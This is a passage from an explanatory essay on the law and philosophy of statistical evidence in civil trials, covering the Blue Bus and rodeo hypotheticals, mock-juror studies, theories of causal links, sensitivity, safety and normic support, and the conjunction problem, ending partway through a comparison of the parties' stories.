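English judges have discussed the problem mainly in cases about disease. Enid Costello died of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, after breathing asbestos dust both at work and in the general atmosphere. According to UKSC Blog's *Case Comment*, her employer, Greif, was responsible for exposure that raised her total by only 18%. If the risk rises in proportion to exposure, the probability that Greif's asbestos caused her illness was 18/118, or about 15%.

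In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), the employer, Greif, argued that the estate of a worker who had died of mesothelioma had to prove that Greif had more than doubled her exposure. The UK Supreme Court called this the "doubles the risk" test. It follows the same reasoning as the relative risk in *Alexander*: an exposure that more than doubles the risk of a disease probably caused an exposed patient's illness. The court refused to apply the test to mesothelioma. Law Gazette's *Negligence* explains that scientists knew too little about how the disease begins for anyone to prove its cause in the ordinary way, and that the courts had already created a special rule for such claims. That rule makes an employer liable for materially increasing the risk, so the estate won.

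The claimant in *Sienkiewicz* won on a probability far below 50% because the law had changed what she needed to prove, so the case is not an example of a strong statistic failing.

The justices nevertheless discussed at length whether population statistics could ever prove what caused an individual's illness. Ward points out that these remarks had no direct bearing on the decision and that the court had heard no epidemiological evidence. Lords Phillips and Dyson accepted that strong statistics could be enough in principle. Lord Rodger, Baroness Hale and Lord Kerr wanted further evidence linking the cause to the particular case, and Lord Mance thought statistics alone would be appropriate only "in the rarest of cases".

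Ward agrees with Phillips and Dyson. In the Blue Bus case there is much less evidence than a court would normally expect after a road accident, but in a case about a toxic substance, statistics may be the best evidence available. He also thinks an English judge needs to believe only that a claim is more likely than not, whereas Massachusetts required "actual belief". Ward is more cautious about using group statistics to accuse an individual of wrongdoing. This distinguishes the rodeo case, where the statistic is the only evidence that the spectator did anything wrong, from a case where other evidence has already proved a company's negligence.

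### Experiments on mock jurors

In 1992 the psychologist Gary Wells asked people to decide a lawsuit over a dead dog. Tripp (2010), in *The Effects of Low versus High Cognitive Load on Judgments of Probability*, reproduces the materials. The owner, Mrs Prob, is colour-blind and doesn't know whether the bus that hit her dog was blue or grey. Only the Blue Bus Company and the Grey Bus Company use the road. Wells varied the evidence against the Blue Bus Company:

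- In a traffic version, it runs 80% of the buses on the road.
- In a tyre-track version, the tracks match 80% of its buses and 20% of its rival's.
- In a witness version, an attendant at a nearby weigh station recorded a blue bus shortly before the accident. His records are right 80% of the time.

People gave similar probabilities whether they read bare statistics or the attendant's evidence. But only a small minority found the company liable on the statistics, and far more did on the attendant's evidence. Psychologists call this difference the Wells effect.

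The tyre-track version is especially puzzling because the tracks are a physical trace of the accident, not just a market share, and they support the claim as strongly as the attendant's record does. In Tripp's text, each company has ten buses, and the tracks match eight blue buses and two grey ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.8 divided by 0.2, or 4. The attendant's record has the same ratio, because he writes "blue" for 80% of blue buses and 20% of grey ones. Starting from even odds, either piece of evidence alone makes the claim 80% likely.

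Wells suggested that people want evidence they would have to disbelieve if the claim were false. A juror who thinks a grey bus hit the dog must conclude that the attendant was wrong, but can accept everything the investigator said about the tracks. *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence* (Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé, 1999) repeated the experiment and tested several explanations. According to Tripp, the results counted against Wells's theory. The paper also found that people accepted a conclusion from a computer program as readily as one from a human witness, so the effect is not simply a preference for human testimony.

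The best-supported explanation was that people hesitate when they can easily imagine the defendant being innocent. The researchers varied how closely the tracks matched in order to make a grey bus easier or harder to imagine. However, direct measures of what participants imagined explained only part of the difference in verdicts. Also in 1999, Sykes and Johnson tested whether verdicts depended on how surprised people would be to learn that the less likely company was responsible. Surprise helped explain verdicts when a witness said he believed the Blue Bus Company had killed the dog, but not when people had only the statistics.

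Tripp gave 152 students either the tyre tracks or the attendant's evidence, with a probability of 80% or 40%. Before reading the case, each student memorised a sequence of two or seven colours. The longer sequence was meant to leave less attention for deliberate reasoning. The results gave some support to the idea that people estimate probabilities quickly but reach verdicts by slower thought, though Tripp called for further studies. Arkes, Shoots-Reinhard and Mayes (2012), in *Disjunction Between Probability and Verdict in Juror Decision Making*, reported five more experiments on the gap between probability estimates and verdicts.

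The experiments are good evidence that people want something besides a probability above one half, but they do not show that people are mistaken to want it. A juror who follows the test in *Sargent* can, without contradiction, think a claim is 80% likely and reject it because they do not believe it.

### Leggatt's poll

Before his 2023 lecture, Leggatt put the Blue Bus case to his audience at a legal conference. About two thirds of those who answered said that the 80% statistic was sufficient. In the lecture, he still said that most people would call such evidence insufficient.

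Leggatt asked whether the evidence was "sufficient to prove the claimant's case to the civil standard of proof", while Wells asked people to give a verdict. Leggatt also told his audience to draw no inference from either side's failure to produce more evidence, whereas Wells's participants could wonder why nobody had produced the companies' schedules. A legal audience may also be more inclined to read "balance of probabilities" literally. Since Leggatt did not ask a second group about a witness, we cannot tell from his poll which of these differences mattered, or whether the audience would have trusted a witness even more.

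### Would better evidence have turned up?

Some defenders of the threshold reading argue that the probability in the Blue Bus case is lower than 80%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this reply to the legal scholar David Kaye, who finds it suspicious when a plaintiff offers nothing but a statistic.

Suppose that if the defendant's bus hit the pedestrian, a proper investigation would have only a 20% chance of finding nothing more than the market share. If another company's bus hit her, the chance of finding nothing more against the defendant would be 90%. The absence of better evidence then has a likelihood ratio of 2/9. It lowers the odds that the defendant's bus hit her from 4:1 to 8:9, a probability of about 47%, so the pedestrian loses.

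A bus company usually knows where its buses were, so its silence as the defendant can have the opposite effect, as the van driver's deletion of the recording did. The reply is plausible when the claimant could have investigated and didn't, but it doesn't justify rejecting every claim that rests on a statistic.

This reply also fails in the rodeo case, which assumes that there is no better evidence. One could blame the organisers for not issuing tickets, as Nance's theory might, but that would justify penalising them without giving any reason to think the spectator paid.

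### Which group should the statistic describe?

The reference-class problem is that a person or a bus belongs to many groups with different statistics, and it can be unclear which statistic to use. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, 3% of smokers and 0.1% of people who exercise regularly have lung cancer, but neither figure gives the risk for a smoker who exercises regularly.

A company might run 80% of the blue buses in town but only 30% of those on one street at night. If the pedestrian was on that street at night, the 30% figure is more relevant, and she should lose. If a court knows the proportions vary widely and has only the figure for the whole town, it has good reason to distrust the 80% figure. But if the company runs between 70% and 90% of the buses on every route at every hour, the choice of group makes no difference to the verdict.

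The problem is less obvious at the rodeo because the count covers the crowd the spectator was sitting in. But the margin is so small that almost any fact about him could reverse the result. If regular visitors paid slightly more often than others and he was a regular visitor, the probability could fall below one half. If only 300 people had paid, the result would be harder to reverse.

Critics of this reply point out that witnesses also belong to many groups. For example, a witness may be nervous but give a detailed description, and the error rate for nervous witnesses may differ from the rate for witnesses who give detailed descriptions. The reference-class problem is therefore a reason to look for the most relevant reliable figure, but it does not justify treating statistics differently from testimony.

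### Who would pay, and who would take care?

A rule that produces fewer mistakes can still have bad effects. Suppose unidentified buses cause 100 accidents a year, each costing £10,000. A company with 80% of the buses causes about £800,000 of harm, but on the threshold reading it would pay the full £1 million. Its smaller rival would pay nothing and have less reason to drive carefully. *Causality and Association* (2007) describes a similar objection from Lord Mackay, that a taxi company responsible for 75% of accidents would have to pay for all of them.

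This objection is a good argument against making the larger company pay in full, but it gives little reason to reject the claims. If every pedestrian loses, neither company pays for any of the 100 accidents. Awards by market share, as in *Sindell*, would give both companies a stronger incentive to take care. The objection also doesn't apply to the tyre-track version, because the two companies have the same number of buses.

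David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher argue that the law should give people a reason to obey it. If the rodeo's organisers can use the attendance count against everyone, a spectator who pays is just as likely to lose a lawsuit as one who climbs the fence. The organisers would also have less reason to issue tickets. Ross doubts that such cases are common enough to affect what people do, and thinks it unclear why the point should matter if it is purely theoretical. But it seems fair for a spectator who paid to complain that paying did nothing to protect him, even if the case never happens again.

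### Does the statistic favour either side?

Edward Cheng and Sean Sullivan, two American legal scholars, argue that naked statistics have a likelihood ratio of 1. The organisers could present the same attendance figures whether or not the spectator had paid, so the figures do not help the court decide which is true. If the court starts from even odds, the probability that the spectator did not pay stays at exactly 50% and the organisers lose. By the same reasoning, the pedestrian in the Blue Bus case would also lose.

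Christian Dahlman replies that the ratio can be well above 1 on plausible assumptions. Suppose that 5% of spectators fail to pay at a typical rodeo. Before anybody counts the money, the odds that this spectator failed to pay are 1 to 19. After the count, they are 501 to 499, so the count has multiplied the odds by about 19. The ratio is 1 only if the court knows the proportion beforehand and uses it as the starting point, but then the court starts at 50.1%.

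The final probability is the same either way. The argument prevents the threshold reading from giving an unwelcome result only if courts must start from even odds and ignore what they know about the crowd. It also gives no reason to reject the tyre tracks, which have a ratio of 4.

### Could the intuition be a bias?

The most direct reply is that plaintiffs should sometimes win on statistics, and that reluctance to let them is a prejudice. *Statistical Evidence* (2022) defends this view for both criminal and civil trials. Shaviro's *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice* suggests that a statistic may simply make the risk of error more obvious. A court that relies on an eyewitness also risks being wrong, but the testimony comes without a stated error rate.

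According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Brian Hedden, Mark Colyvan and Ross also suggest that people may judge more realistic cases differently. Ross tests this by adding details to the Blue Bus case. One company runs 75% of the buses on the route and its rival runs 25%. Tyre marks at the scene match 90% of the first company's buses and 5% of the rival's. A hubcap from the offending bus matches 96% of the first company's buses and 2% of the rival's.

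Each item is still a statistic. If the tyres and hubcaps are independent within each fleet, the odds are 3 × 18 × 48, or 2,592 to 1, and it is hard to believe that the claimant should lose. A general ban on statistical proof is therefore too strong. But 75% might still be too little by itself, because someone could accept odds of 2,592 to 1 as sufficient while requiring statistical evidence to establish a probability much higher than 50%.

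DNA evidence raises the same question in criminal cases. In a "cold hit", police find a suspect by searching a database, and there may be little evidence besides the match and the estimated chance of a coincidence. Some American appeal courts have upheld convictions on such evidence. In a 2008 Missouri case, a judge considered DNA evidence sufficient where the chance that someone else was the source was one in a quintillion and the location, quantity and type of the material ruled out casual contact.

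Ross adds a moral argument in *Justice in Epistemic Gaps*. Writers worry about making an innocent company pay, but a rule against statistics also leaves injured people without compensation, however careless the companies were. Ross thinks courts should sometimes rely on statistics when several parties took similar risks and nobody can identify the one that caused the harm. Ross's main example, the asbestos cases, supports changing the rules of liability more than the threshold reading, since Mrs Costello's estate won with a probability of only about 15%.

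The moral argument is strong for an injured pedestrian suing a large bus company. It is much weaker for the rodeo organisers, because they could have issued tickets and they lost only the price of a seat, while the spectator may have done nothing wrong.

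## Must the evidence be connected to the facts of the case?

Many philosophers think courts are right to rule against the pedestrian in the Blue Bus case. They think a witness would give the court something that no market share could, however large, but they disagree about what that is.

### A causal link

In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argues that the evidence must be causally connected to the disputed fact. In her example, a taxi weaving across the road at night forces a woman to swerve into a parked car. She could see that it was a taxi, but not what colour it was. Red Cab operated six in ten of the taxis in town that night, and Green Cab operated the rest. Red Cab is therefore 60% likely to be responsible, but most people feel uncomfortable about making it pay.

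If a witness says the taxi looked red, the taxi's being red would explain why he says so. Evidence can also help explain the accident. If Red Cab had given its drivers a party that evening that turned into a drunken brawl, the party would help explain why one of its taxis caused the accident. Or the evidence and the accident may have a common cause. If a red taxi with a drunk driver hit another parked car four blocks further on, the driver's drunkenness could explain both collisions. The mere number of red taxis in town has none of these causal links to the accident.

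Thomson allows statistical evidence that has the right kind of link to the claim. Suppose a rejected job applicant shows that the racial make-up of an employer's workforce differs widely from that of the local population. These figures have the right kind of link to the applicant's claim because an intention to discriminate would explain both the figures and the rejection.

Thomson explains why the link matters with the example of Alfred, who knows that his friend Bert holds five of the 100 tickets in a lottery. Alfred believes, correctly, that Bert will lose. He is 95% likely to be right, but he does not know that Bert will lose, because nothing he knows guarantees it. A jury that relies on a statistic is in the same position. Since its verdict causes other people to take the defendant's money, Thomson thinks it is unjust for the verdict to be right only by luck.

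Courts can rarely be certain that they have facts that guarantee the defendant's liability, so Thomson adjusts the requirement to the standard of proof. In a civil case, jurors must think it more probable than not that they have such facts. Critics say that all evidence is ultimately statistical, because we trust witnesses only as far as people in similar conditions tend to be right. She replies that we can use statistics to judge how sure to be that the taxi's colour caused the testimony, but this does not make the testimony itself a mere statistic.

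Thomson's standard is stricter than the threshold reading. Suppose the taxi is equally likely to be red or green before the witness testifies, and the witness sees the colour properly 40% of the time and otherwise guesses at random between the two. His report is right 70% of the time, but 30 of those 70 percentage points come from lucky guesses. The probability that the taxi's colour caused his report is only 40%, so the plaintiff loses. A plaintiff can never win on Thomson's standard with a claim less than 50% likely, because no fact can guarantee something false.

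Her account also fits what mock jurors did when they had only tyre tracks. The tracks matched some buses of both companies, so they were causally linked to a type of tyre but not to the Blue Bus Company in particular. But suppose 80 blue buses and one grey bus have the type of tyre that left the tracks. The Blue Bus Company is almost 99% likely to be responsible, yet the evidence is still not specific to it. Without the grey bus, the same tracks would have been enough. It is hard to see why one bus should make so much difference. Thomson could say that some features distinguish one company's buses better than others, but then she would need to explain why a large market share cannot distinguish them too.

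### Sensitivity and incentives

In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012) ask what the court would have believed if the claim had been false. They call a person's belief sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false.

Another example is a lottery. Suppose you believe your ticket lost, and your only reason is that it had a one-in-a-million chance of winning. You would have believed the same if it had won. If you instead read the winning numbers in a newspaper, you would probably have read different numbers if your ticket had won. Most people would say that only the newspaper lets you know that you lost, even if the overall probability of error is the same in both cases.

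Similarly, if another company's bus had hit the pedestrian, a reliable witness would probably not have blamed the Blue Bus Company, but the company's market share would have been the same. A finding based on the witness's testimony is therefore sensitive, unlike one based on market share.

Ross objects that a false verdict can never be sensitive, since the court reached it even though the claim was false. Yet a court can act reasonably when honest witnesses mislead it. A defender can reply that the test applies to the method, so it is enough that such witnesses usually report something different when the facts differ. The defender then has to say how reliable the method must be and which cases count as using the same method.

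The tyre tracks present another difficulty. If a grey bus had hit the dog, there would have been an 80% chance of it leaving a different kind of track. The tracks are therefore about as sensitive as the attendant's record, but people were much less willing to find the company liable based on the tracks.

Enoch and colleagues do not think sensitivity is a good enough reason to exclude evidence. They ask readers to choose a criminal justice system for their children to live under. Courts in one system convict only when they know the accused is guilty, while courts in the other do not require knowledge but convict fewer innocent people. They argue that choosing the first system would be a kind of fetishism, and they develop this charge in *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?* (2021).

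Instead, they rely on their incentive argument about the rodeo, which they adapted from the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico's work on evidence of bad character. When someone is deciding whether to break the law, his past is already fixed, so he has less reason to obey if courts convict people because of their past. Relying on the attendance count weakens the incentive to obey the law in the same way.

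The law gives a spectator a reason to pay only if paying means the court will not hold him liable. If he climbs the fence instead and is tried, the corresponding condition is that the court would not have held him liable if he had paid, which is what sensitivity requires. Sensitivity, which seems important for knowledge, therefore also helps the law influence what people do.

Enoch and colleagues accept that courts should use a statistic when excluding it would not improve incentives enough to justify the loss of accuracy. They leave open how a rule about statistics would affect a bus company's general decisions about precautions and drivers' hours. Their argument is therefore much stronger for the rodeo case than for the Blue Bus case.

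### Could the belief easily have been false?

In *Legal Epistemology and Legal Proof*, the law professor Michael Pardo (2026) thinks the strength of evidence depends more on safety than on sensitivity. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false. Suppose a witness identifies a man from a photograph but would have identified anyone whose photograph the police showed him. His identification is weak evidence even if it is correct, because it could easily have been wrong.

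Suppose a witness would be mistaken only if someone had elaborately disguised themselves as the accused. If the accused were innocent, the witness would have seen the disguised person and still blamed the accused. The identification is therefore not sensitive, but it is strong evidence unless there is reason to suspect a disguise. *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* (Enoch and Spectre, 2019) defended sensitivity against Pardo's earlier criticisms and questioned the value of safety.

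Safety can also explain doubts about statistical evidence. Ross points out that a winning lottery ticket is always a close possibility, because the balls only need to fall differently. Similarly, another company's bus could easily have been the one on the road. But Pardo uses safety to help assess items of evidence, not as a test of liability, and he adds that safe evidence can still be weak for other reasons.

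### Ruling out the likeliest errors

Other philosophers focus on how a claim could be wrong. Georgi Gardiner, whose 2019 account Pardo summarises, holds that the party with the burden of proof must rule out the "preponderant error possibilities". These include the most common ways claims of that kind are false and the doubts a judge would most expect to see.

In the Blue Bus case, the claim would most obviously be false if another company's bus hit the pedestrian. The market share makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, as a witness who clearly saw the company's name could. The court can ignore far-fetched possibilities, such as a rival painting the name on its own bus, unless there is evidence of them.

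Pardo argues that this requires too much of claimants. An American court need not consider possibilities that neither party has raised. If two plausible accounts remain, the claimant needs only the better one and does not have to rule out the other. Requiring her to do so would move the civil standard towards "clear and convincing evidence".

A supporter of Gardiner can answer that only the most important errors count, and that a civil court can rule them out on modest evidence. Pardo's first objection is also weaker in England, where *The Popi M* requires judges to allow for causes nobody has identified.

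### Knowing that the claim is probable

Requiring courts to know that a claim is true would be far too strict for civil cases, and nobody can know something false. The philosopher Sarah Moss avoids both problems by changing what the court has to know. In her 2023 account, quoted by Pardo, proof by a preponderance requires that "the factfinder know that the defendant is probably liable". The fact-finder must be more than 50% confident that the defendant is liable, and that degree of confidence must amount to knowledge.

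A court can know that a claim is probably true even if the claim turns out to be false, just as a person can know that a fair die will probably not land on six and then roll a six. A credible witness can give jurors this kind of knowledge, so the pedestrian can win even though witnesses sometimes make mistakes.

It is less clear why the statistic isn't enough. A juror who learns that the defendant runs 80% of the blue buses in town seems to know that one of its buses was probably responsible. Moss, like Gardiner, holds that people know something only if they have ruled out the relevant alternatives. A defender of her account could therefore reply that the juror hasn't ruled out a different probability for this accident, because the company's share might be lower on that street or at that hour. As with the reference-class problem, this reply is weaker if the share is about 80% everywhere.

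Pardo's main objection is that Moss's standard, like Gardiner's, puts too much of the risk of error on the party with the burden of proof. Jurors might reasonably find the plaintiff's account better than the defendant's without knowing that its probability is above one half, and the plaintiff would then lose under Moss's standard. Pardo adds that American judges also use the preponderance standard to decide whether to admit evidence, and that they routinely do so without such knowledge.

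Moss could answer that somebody has to lose when the court does not know which side is probably right. Leggatt's account of the burden of proof has a similar result, although it requires adequate evidence rather than knowledge.

Pardo thinks knowledge, or something like it, is better understood as an aim of the trial than as part of the standard of proof. Suppose the police plant cocaine on a man who, unknown to them, is carrying cocaine of his own. The jury correctly convicts him of possession on what looks like good evidence, but the verdict is still flawed. Pardo says that if the false evidence is discovered, American law entitles the man to a new trial even if other evidence shows that he was guilty. The verdict should therefore be true because of the evidence, not by coincidence. Thomson's objection to lucky verdicts rests on a similar idea.

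### Errors that need explaining

Martin Smith thinks the difference lies in what we would need to explain if the evidence turned out to be misleading. Suppose a witness says that the bus was blue, but it was red. There must be some explanation. Perhaps she misremembered, lied or saw it in bad light. But if 95% of the buses in a town are blue and a red one caused the accident, we need no special explanation, because it could "just so happen" that the bus was one of the other 5%.

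Smith calls this normic support. Evidence normically supports a claim if it would be less normal, in the sense of needing more explanation, for the evidence to be true and the claim false than for both to be true. On this view, a civil claim is proved if the evidence normically supports it, which a witness's testimony can do but a market share cannot. Unlike a knowledge requirement, this test allows a false verdict to be justified.

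The idea also offers a solution to the conjunction problem. If each element of a claim would need a special explanation to be false, so would the whole claim, because it is false only if at least one element is false. But the whole claim can still be improbable. Smith notes that fraud can have six elements. If they are independent and each is 80% likely, the probability that all six are true is only about 26%.

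Ross objects that whether an error needs explaining may depend on how much we know. A psychologist who has studied witnesses may not be surprised when one is wrong. In future, courts might hear testimony together with its error rate, and the testimony would then look much like statistical evidence. Smith can reply that an error may need explaining even when it is not surprising. The psychologist expects many mistakes but still assumes that each one has a cause, such as stress or poor light.

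That reply clarifies the distinction but does not explain why the distinction should matter to a court. As Enoch and colleagues point out, a mistake that needs no explanation harms the losing party just as much as one that does.

### A red bus in a blue town

In *Civil Liability and the 50%+ Standard of Proof*, Smith uses the difference between witnesses and statistics to argue that a plaintiff should sometimes win with a claim that is less than 50% likely. He starts from three premises:

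- A court should never hold a defendant liable on a naked statistic.
- A court may hold a defendant liable on a witness's testimony.
- A court should treat the plaintiff and the defendant equally, except that the plaintiff must produce evidence first.

A town has two bus companies, Blue and Red. A bus damages someone's property, and the owner sues one of the companies. Smith compares three versions of the case.

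| Case | Plaintiff's evidence | Defendant's evidence | Who should win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic against Blue | 95% of the town's buses are Blue | None | Blue |
| Witness against Blue | A witness says the bus was Blue | None | The plaintiff |
| Witness against Red | A witness says the bus was Red | 95% of the town's buses are Blue | ? |

The premises settle the two cases against Blue. In the case against Red, the witness's testimony is enough for the plaintiff to win unless Red can answer it. Red's only answer is the statistic, which supports the claim that the bus was Blue just as strongly as when the plaintiff used it against Blue. Smith argues that if the statistic was too weak to win the case for a plaintiff, it should be too weak to save a defendant. Otherwise defendants could rely on evidence that plaintiffs cannot use. The court should therefore find against Red.

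Equality allows some evidence to be more useful to one side than the other. Red could answer the witness by showing that nobody could have told the colours apart in that light, but this would not help a plaintiff prove that the bus was Blue. It would only cancel the testimony, leaving the plaintiff with no case. The statistic instead supports the opposite conclusion.

Smith then calculates how likely the claim against Red is. He supposes that the witness has a 76% chance of correctly identifying a Red bus and an 8% chance of mistaking a Blue bus for a Red one. The odds that the bus was Red are:

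(0.76 / 0.08) × (0.05 / 0.95) = 9.5 × 1/19 = 1/2

Odds of 1 to 2 are a probability of about 33%. In 10,000 such accidents, 9,500 would involve Blue buses, and the witness would wrongly call 760 of them Red. The witness would correctly identify 380 of the 500 Red buses, so only 380 of the 1,140 reports of a Red bus would be right. Even if the witness were very reliable, correctly identifying 90% of Red buses and mistaking only 5% of Blue buses for Red, the claim would be only about 49% likely. If Smith is right, the plaintiff should win even though the probability is below 50%.

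### Is this base-rate neglect?

The obvious objection is that Smith's court commits base-rate neglect, the well-known mistake of giving too little weight to how common something is because of striking information about a particular case. Suppose one person in 100 has a disease, and a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has only about a 17% chance of having the disease, but many people think it is almost certain. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found the same kind of error in an example much like the case against Red.

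Smith replies that a court makes this mistake only if it overestimates the probability. His court can accept that the claim is just 33% likely and would still find against Red, because Red did not adequately explain why the witness reported a Red bus.

Smith derives the verdict in the case against Red from the principle of equality and the two verdicts about Blue, rather than from an intuition about Red's case. Neither of the cases against Blue involves combining a witness's testimony with a conflicting statistic. This provides a reply to critics who might say that the verdict about Red seems right only because people tend to neglect base rates.

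This answers the objection that the arithmetic is wrong, but it does not show that the verdict is good. The court would know that about two in three such findings were wrong. Smith suggests that people who did not know whether they would be plaintiffs or defendants would choose his rule because it treats both sides more equally. But they would also want to avoid mistakes. If the claim is for £9,000, a finding against Red leaves an average of £6,000 with the wrong party, compared with £3,000 for a finding in Red's favour.

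The same calculation also supports the plaintiff who uses the statistic against Blue, since her claim is 95% likely. So anyone who rejects Smith's conclusion because it leads to too many mistakes also has a reason to reject his first premise. His argument may be better read as showing the drawbacks of a complete ban on naked statistics.

Another response is to require both a probability above 50% and something more, such as Thomson's causal link or Moss's knowledge. The claim against Blue would then fail because the statistic doesn't meet the second requirement, and the claim against Red would fail because it is too improbable. Supporters could say that this result follows from giving the plaintiff the burden of proof. Smith would answer that the burden requires the plaintiff to produce evidence first, but does not justify letting only defendants win with a statistic.

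### Probabilities from a causal model

Thomson's causal analysis is compatible with a probability threshold. *Just Probabilities* (Lee-Stronach, 2023) combines her analysis with formal methods of causal inference. It argues that standards of proof are thresholds of probability, but that a court needs more than statistics to derive the right probability.

The connection might matter when the evidence is a bus company's market share. Suppose Blue runs 80 of a town's 100 buses and Red runs 20, but each Red bus causes five times as many accidents as each Blue one, perhaps because Red's drivers work longer hours. Blue then causes 80 accidents for every 100 that Red causes, so the probability that Blue caused a particular accident is about 44%, not 80%. Market share gives the right probability only under the causal assumption that each Blue bus is as likely to cause an accident as each Red one.

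This is a good reason not to treat every percentage as the probability that the plaintiff's claim is true, but it does not solve the whole puzzle. If the court learned that both companies' buses were equally dangerous, Blue's share of the accidents would be 80% again, and someone who still thought the plaintiff should lose would need another reason.

### Do courts ask these questions?

Pardo objects that most of these theories misdescribe how American law decides whether evidence is sufficient. A judge asks whether a reasonable jury could find for the party with the burden of proof, not which verdict is the one correct one. If a reasonable jury could find for either side, the case goes to the jury, and either verdict is acceptable. Smith writes that it would be troubling for two courts to reach different verdicts on equivalent evidence. Pardo replies that if only one verdict were permissible,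 there would usually be no reason to hold a jury trial.

Pardo also thinks the Blue Bus case is a puzzle only if one assumes that the market share measures the strength of the evidence and that the standard of proof is a number. Without those assumptions, it is just a case with too little information to decide. He believes that courts compare the parties' explanations. His frequent co-author Ronald Allen (2021), in *Naturalized Epistemology and the Law of Evidence*, criticises philosophers' "weird hypotheticals" and doubts that talk of safety and sensitivity adds much, since courts have dealt with false memories and stereotypes for hundreds of years without it.

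Philosophers can reply that the judge's question is incomplete until we know what a reasonable jury has to find, and their theories can be read as accounts of what that is. For instance, a judge could ask whether a reasonable jury could know that the defendant is probably liable. This question would still leave room for two juries to disagree.

The puzzle also arises in real rulings on sufficiency. Betty Smith's case against Rapid Transit, for example, never reached the jury. A court cannot leave a case undecided because it has too little information, and philosophers are trying to explain why an 80% market share should count as too little. Pardo accepts that there may be good reasons to adopt a standard like Moss's or Gardiner's, but he objects that neither describes the standard American courts use now.

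His strongest support is *Tyson Foods, Inc. v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), in which workers at a meat plant claimed pay for time spent putting on and taking off protective gear. They used average times to prove how long individual workers had taken. The US Supreme Court accepted this evidence and refused to make a general distinction between statistical and individual evidence. Enoch and Spectre replied that the averages proved only something about the circumstances, while a market share bears directly on who is liable. Pardo finds this distinction unclear because the averages helped prove the main disputed fact. Ross also notes that nobody has clearly defined what makes evidence statistical.

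The Tyson case is hard for theories that require sensitivity. The average would have been almost the same if one worker had taken much less time than the rest, so a finding about that worker based on the average is not sensitive. Thomson's account handles the case better, because the workers had to put on similar gear in the same plant, which helps explain both the average and each worker's time. The incentive argument also favours the workers, because excluding the averages would have rewarded Tyson for failing to keep adequate records of the time.

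## Should a court compare the parties' accounts instead?

*Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof* (Cheng, 2013) gives the example of a motorist who sues another driver for a neck injury. She must prove that he was speeding and that the crash caused her injury. He says he was within the limit and that her neck was already injured. If her two allegations are independent and each is 60% likely, each meets the preponderance standard, but the probability that both are true is only 36%.

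This is the conjunction problem, which L. Jonathan Cohen raised in 1977 as an objection to legal probabilism. Some writers think a court can avoid it by comparing the plaintiff's account with the defendant's, instead of with every way her claim could be false.

### One element at a time

In *Varieties of Legal Probabilism*, Stefaniak and Urbaniak (2018) point out that if a court requires the whole claim to be more than 50% likely, how likely one element must be depends on how likely the other is. If speeding is 80% likely, causation must be more than 62.5% likely, but if speeding is 60% likely, causation must be more than 83% likely. Cheng finds it odd that a driver who disputes causation also makes it harder for the plaintiff to prove speeding. But a claim with two doubtful parts can be false in more ways than a claim with one, so a court that wants to avoid mistakes has a reason to be stricter.

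Cohen believed that in practice a plaintiff who proves each element has proved her claim. Schwartz and Sober's survey only partly supports this, since the jury instructions in most American jurisdictions do not clearly say so. Lazic sees no need to calculate the joint probability. If the law requires only that each element pass, the motorist has met the standard, and the choice of standard is a matter of policy. This position is consistent, but it gives up the main argument for a threshold of one half, that it leads to the fewest mistakes. A court that upheld 100 claims like the motorist's would be wrong in about 64 of them. With a third independent element at 60%, it would be wrong in about 78.

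The problem is often less severe because the elements of a claim are seldom independent. If the driver was 60% likely to have been speeding and, given that he was, the crash was 90% likely to have caused the injury, the whole claim is 54% likely (0.6 × 0.9). For two elements that are each 60% likely, the joint probability can be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

The wording of the elements matters too. "His speeding caused her injury" can be true only if he was speeding, so if a court finds that statement more than 50% likely, the whole claim is also more than 50% likely. The problem arises when a court first finds that he was speeding and then treats this as certain when it considers causation, as the local authority's barrister proposed in *Re D*. Stefaniak and Urbaniak add that the problem usually remains even when the elements are dependent, and that it grows with the number of elements. If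 a claim has five elements, and each is 80% likely given that the earlier ones are true, the whole claim is only about 33% likely.

### Support for the parts and for the whole

The statistician Philip Dawid argued in 1987 that the problem comes from measuring the wrong thing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that if likelihood ratios measure support, several independent testimonies together support a combined claim more strongly than any single testimony supports its own part of that claim.

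Suppose the court starts with a probability of 50% for speeding and 50% for causation. One witness raises the probability of speeding to 60%, a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and another does the same for causation. Together they raise the probability of the whole claim from 25% to 36%, and its odds from 1:3 to 9:16. The combined likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.7, higher than the 1.5 for each witness, as Dawid said.

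Rafal Urbaniak showed in 2019 that the ratio for the whole claim can also be lower than the ratio for one of its elements. Suppose the evidence of speeding is much stronger, with a ratio of 9, which makes speeding 90% likely, while causation remains at 60%. The probability of the whole claim then rises from 25% to 54%, which corresponds to a ratio of about 3.5. The evidence therefore supports the whole claim less strongly than the claim that he was speeding.

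This counterexample refutes the general statement, but it is not a problem for a court that only requires a ratio above 1. As long as each witness's evidence depends on just one element, the ratio for the whole claim cannot fall below the smaller of the two ratios, which is 1.5 here. The example that favours Dawid raises a more serious difficulty, because the motorist's claim was still 64% likely to be false even though the witnesses supported it.

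### One story against another

Cheng keeps probabilities but drops the 50% threshold. On his proposal, the plaintiff wins if her story is more probable, given the evidence, than the defendant's story:

Pr(plaintiff's story | E) / Pr(defendant's story | E) > 1

Cheng derives this rule from the harm of a wrong verdict, which he assumes is the same whichever party it goes against. If the defendant only denies the plaintiff's story, as when the parties dispute a single fact such as whether the driver was speeding, the rule is the same as requiring a probability above 50%. But he thinks that in most trials the jury expects the defendant to say what did happen, and that it should compare the plaintiff's story with each alternative separately.

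In the motorist's case there are four possibilities.

| What happened | Probability | Who should win if it is true? |
|---|---|---|
| He was speeding and the crash caused the injury | 0.36 | The plaintiff |
| He was speeding, but her neck was already injured | 0.24 | The defendant |
| He was not speeding, but the crash caused the injury | 0.24 | The defendant |
| He was not speeding and her neck was already injured | 0.16 | The defendant |

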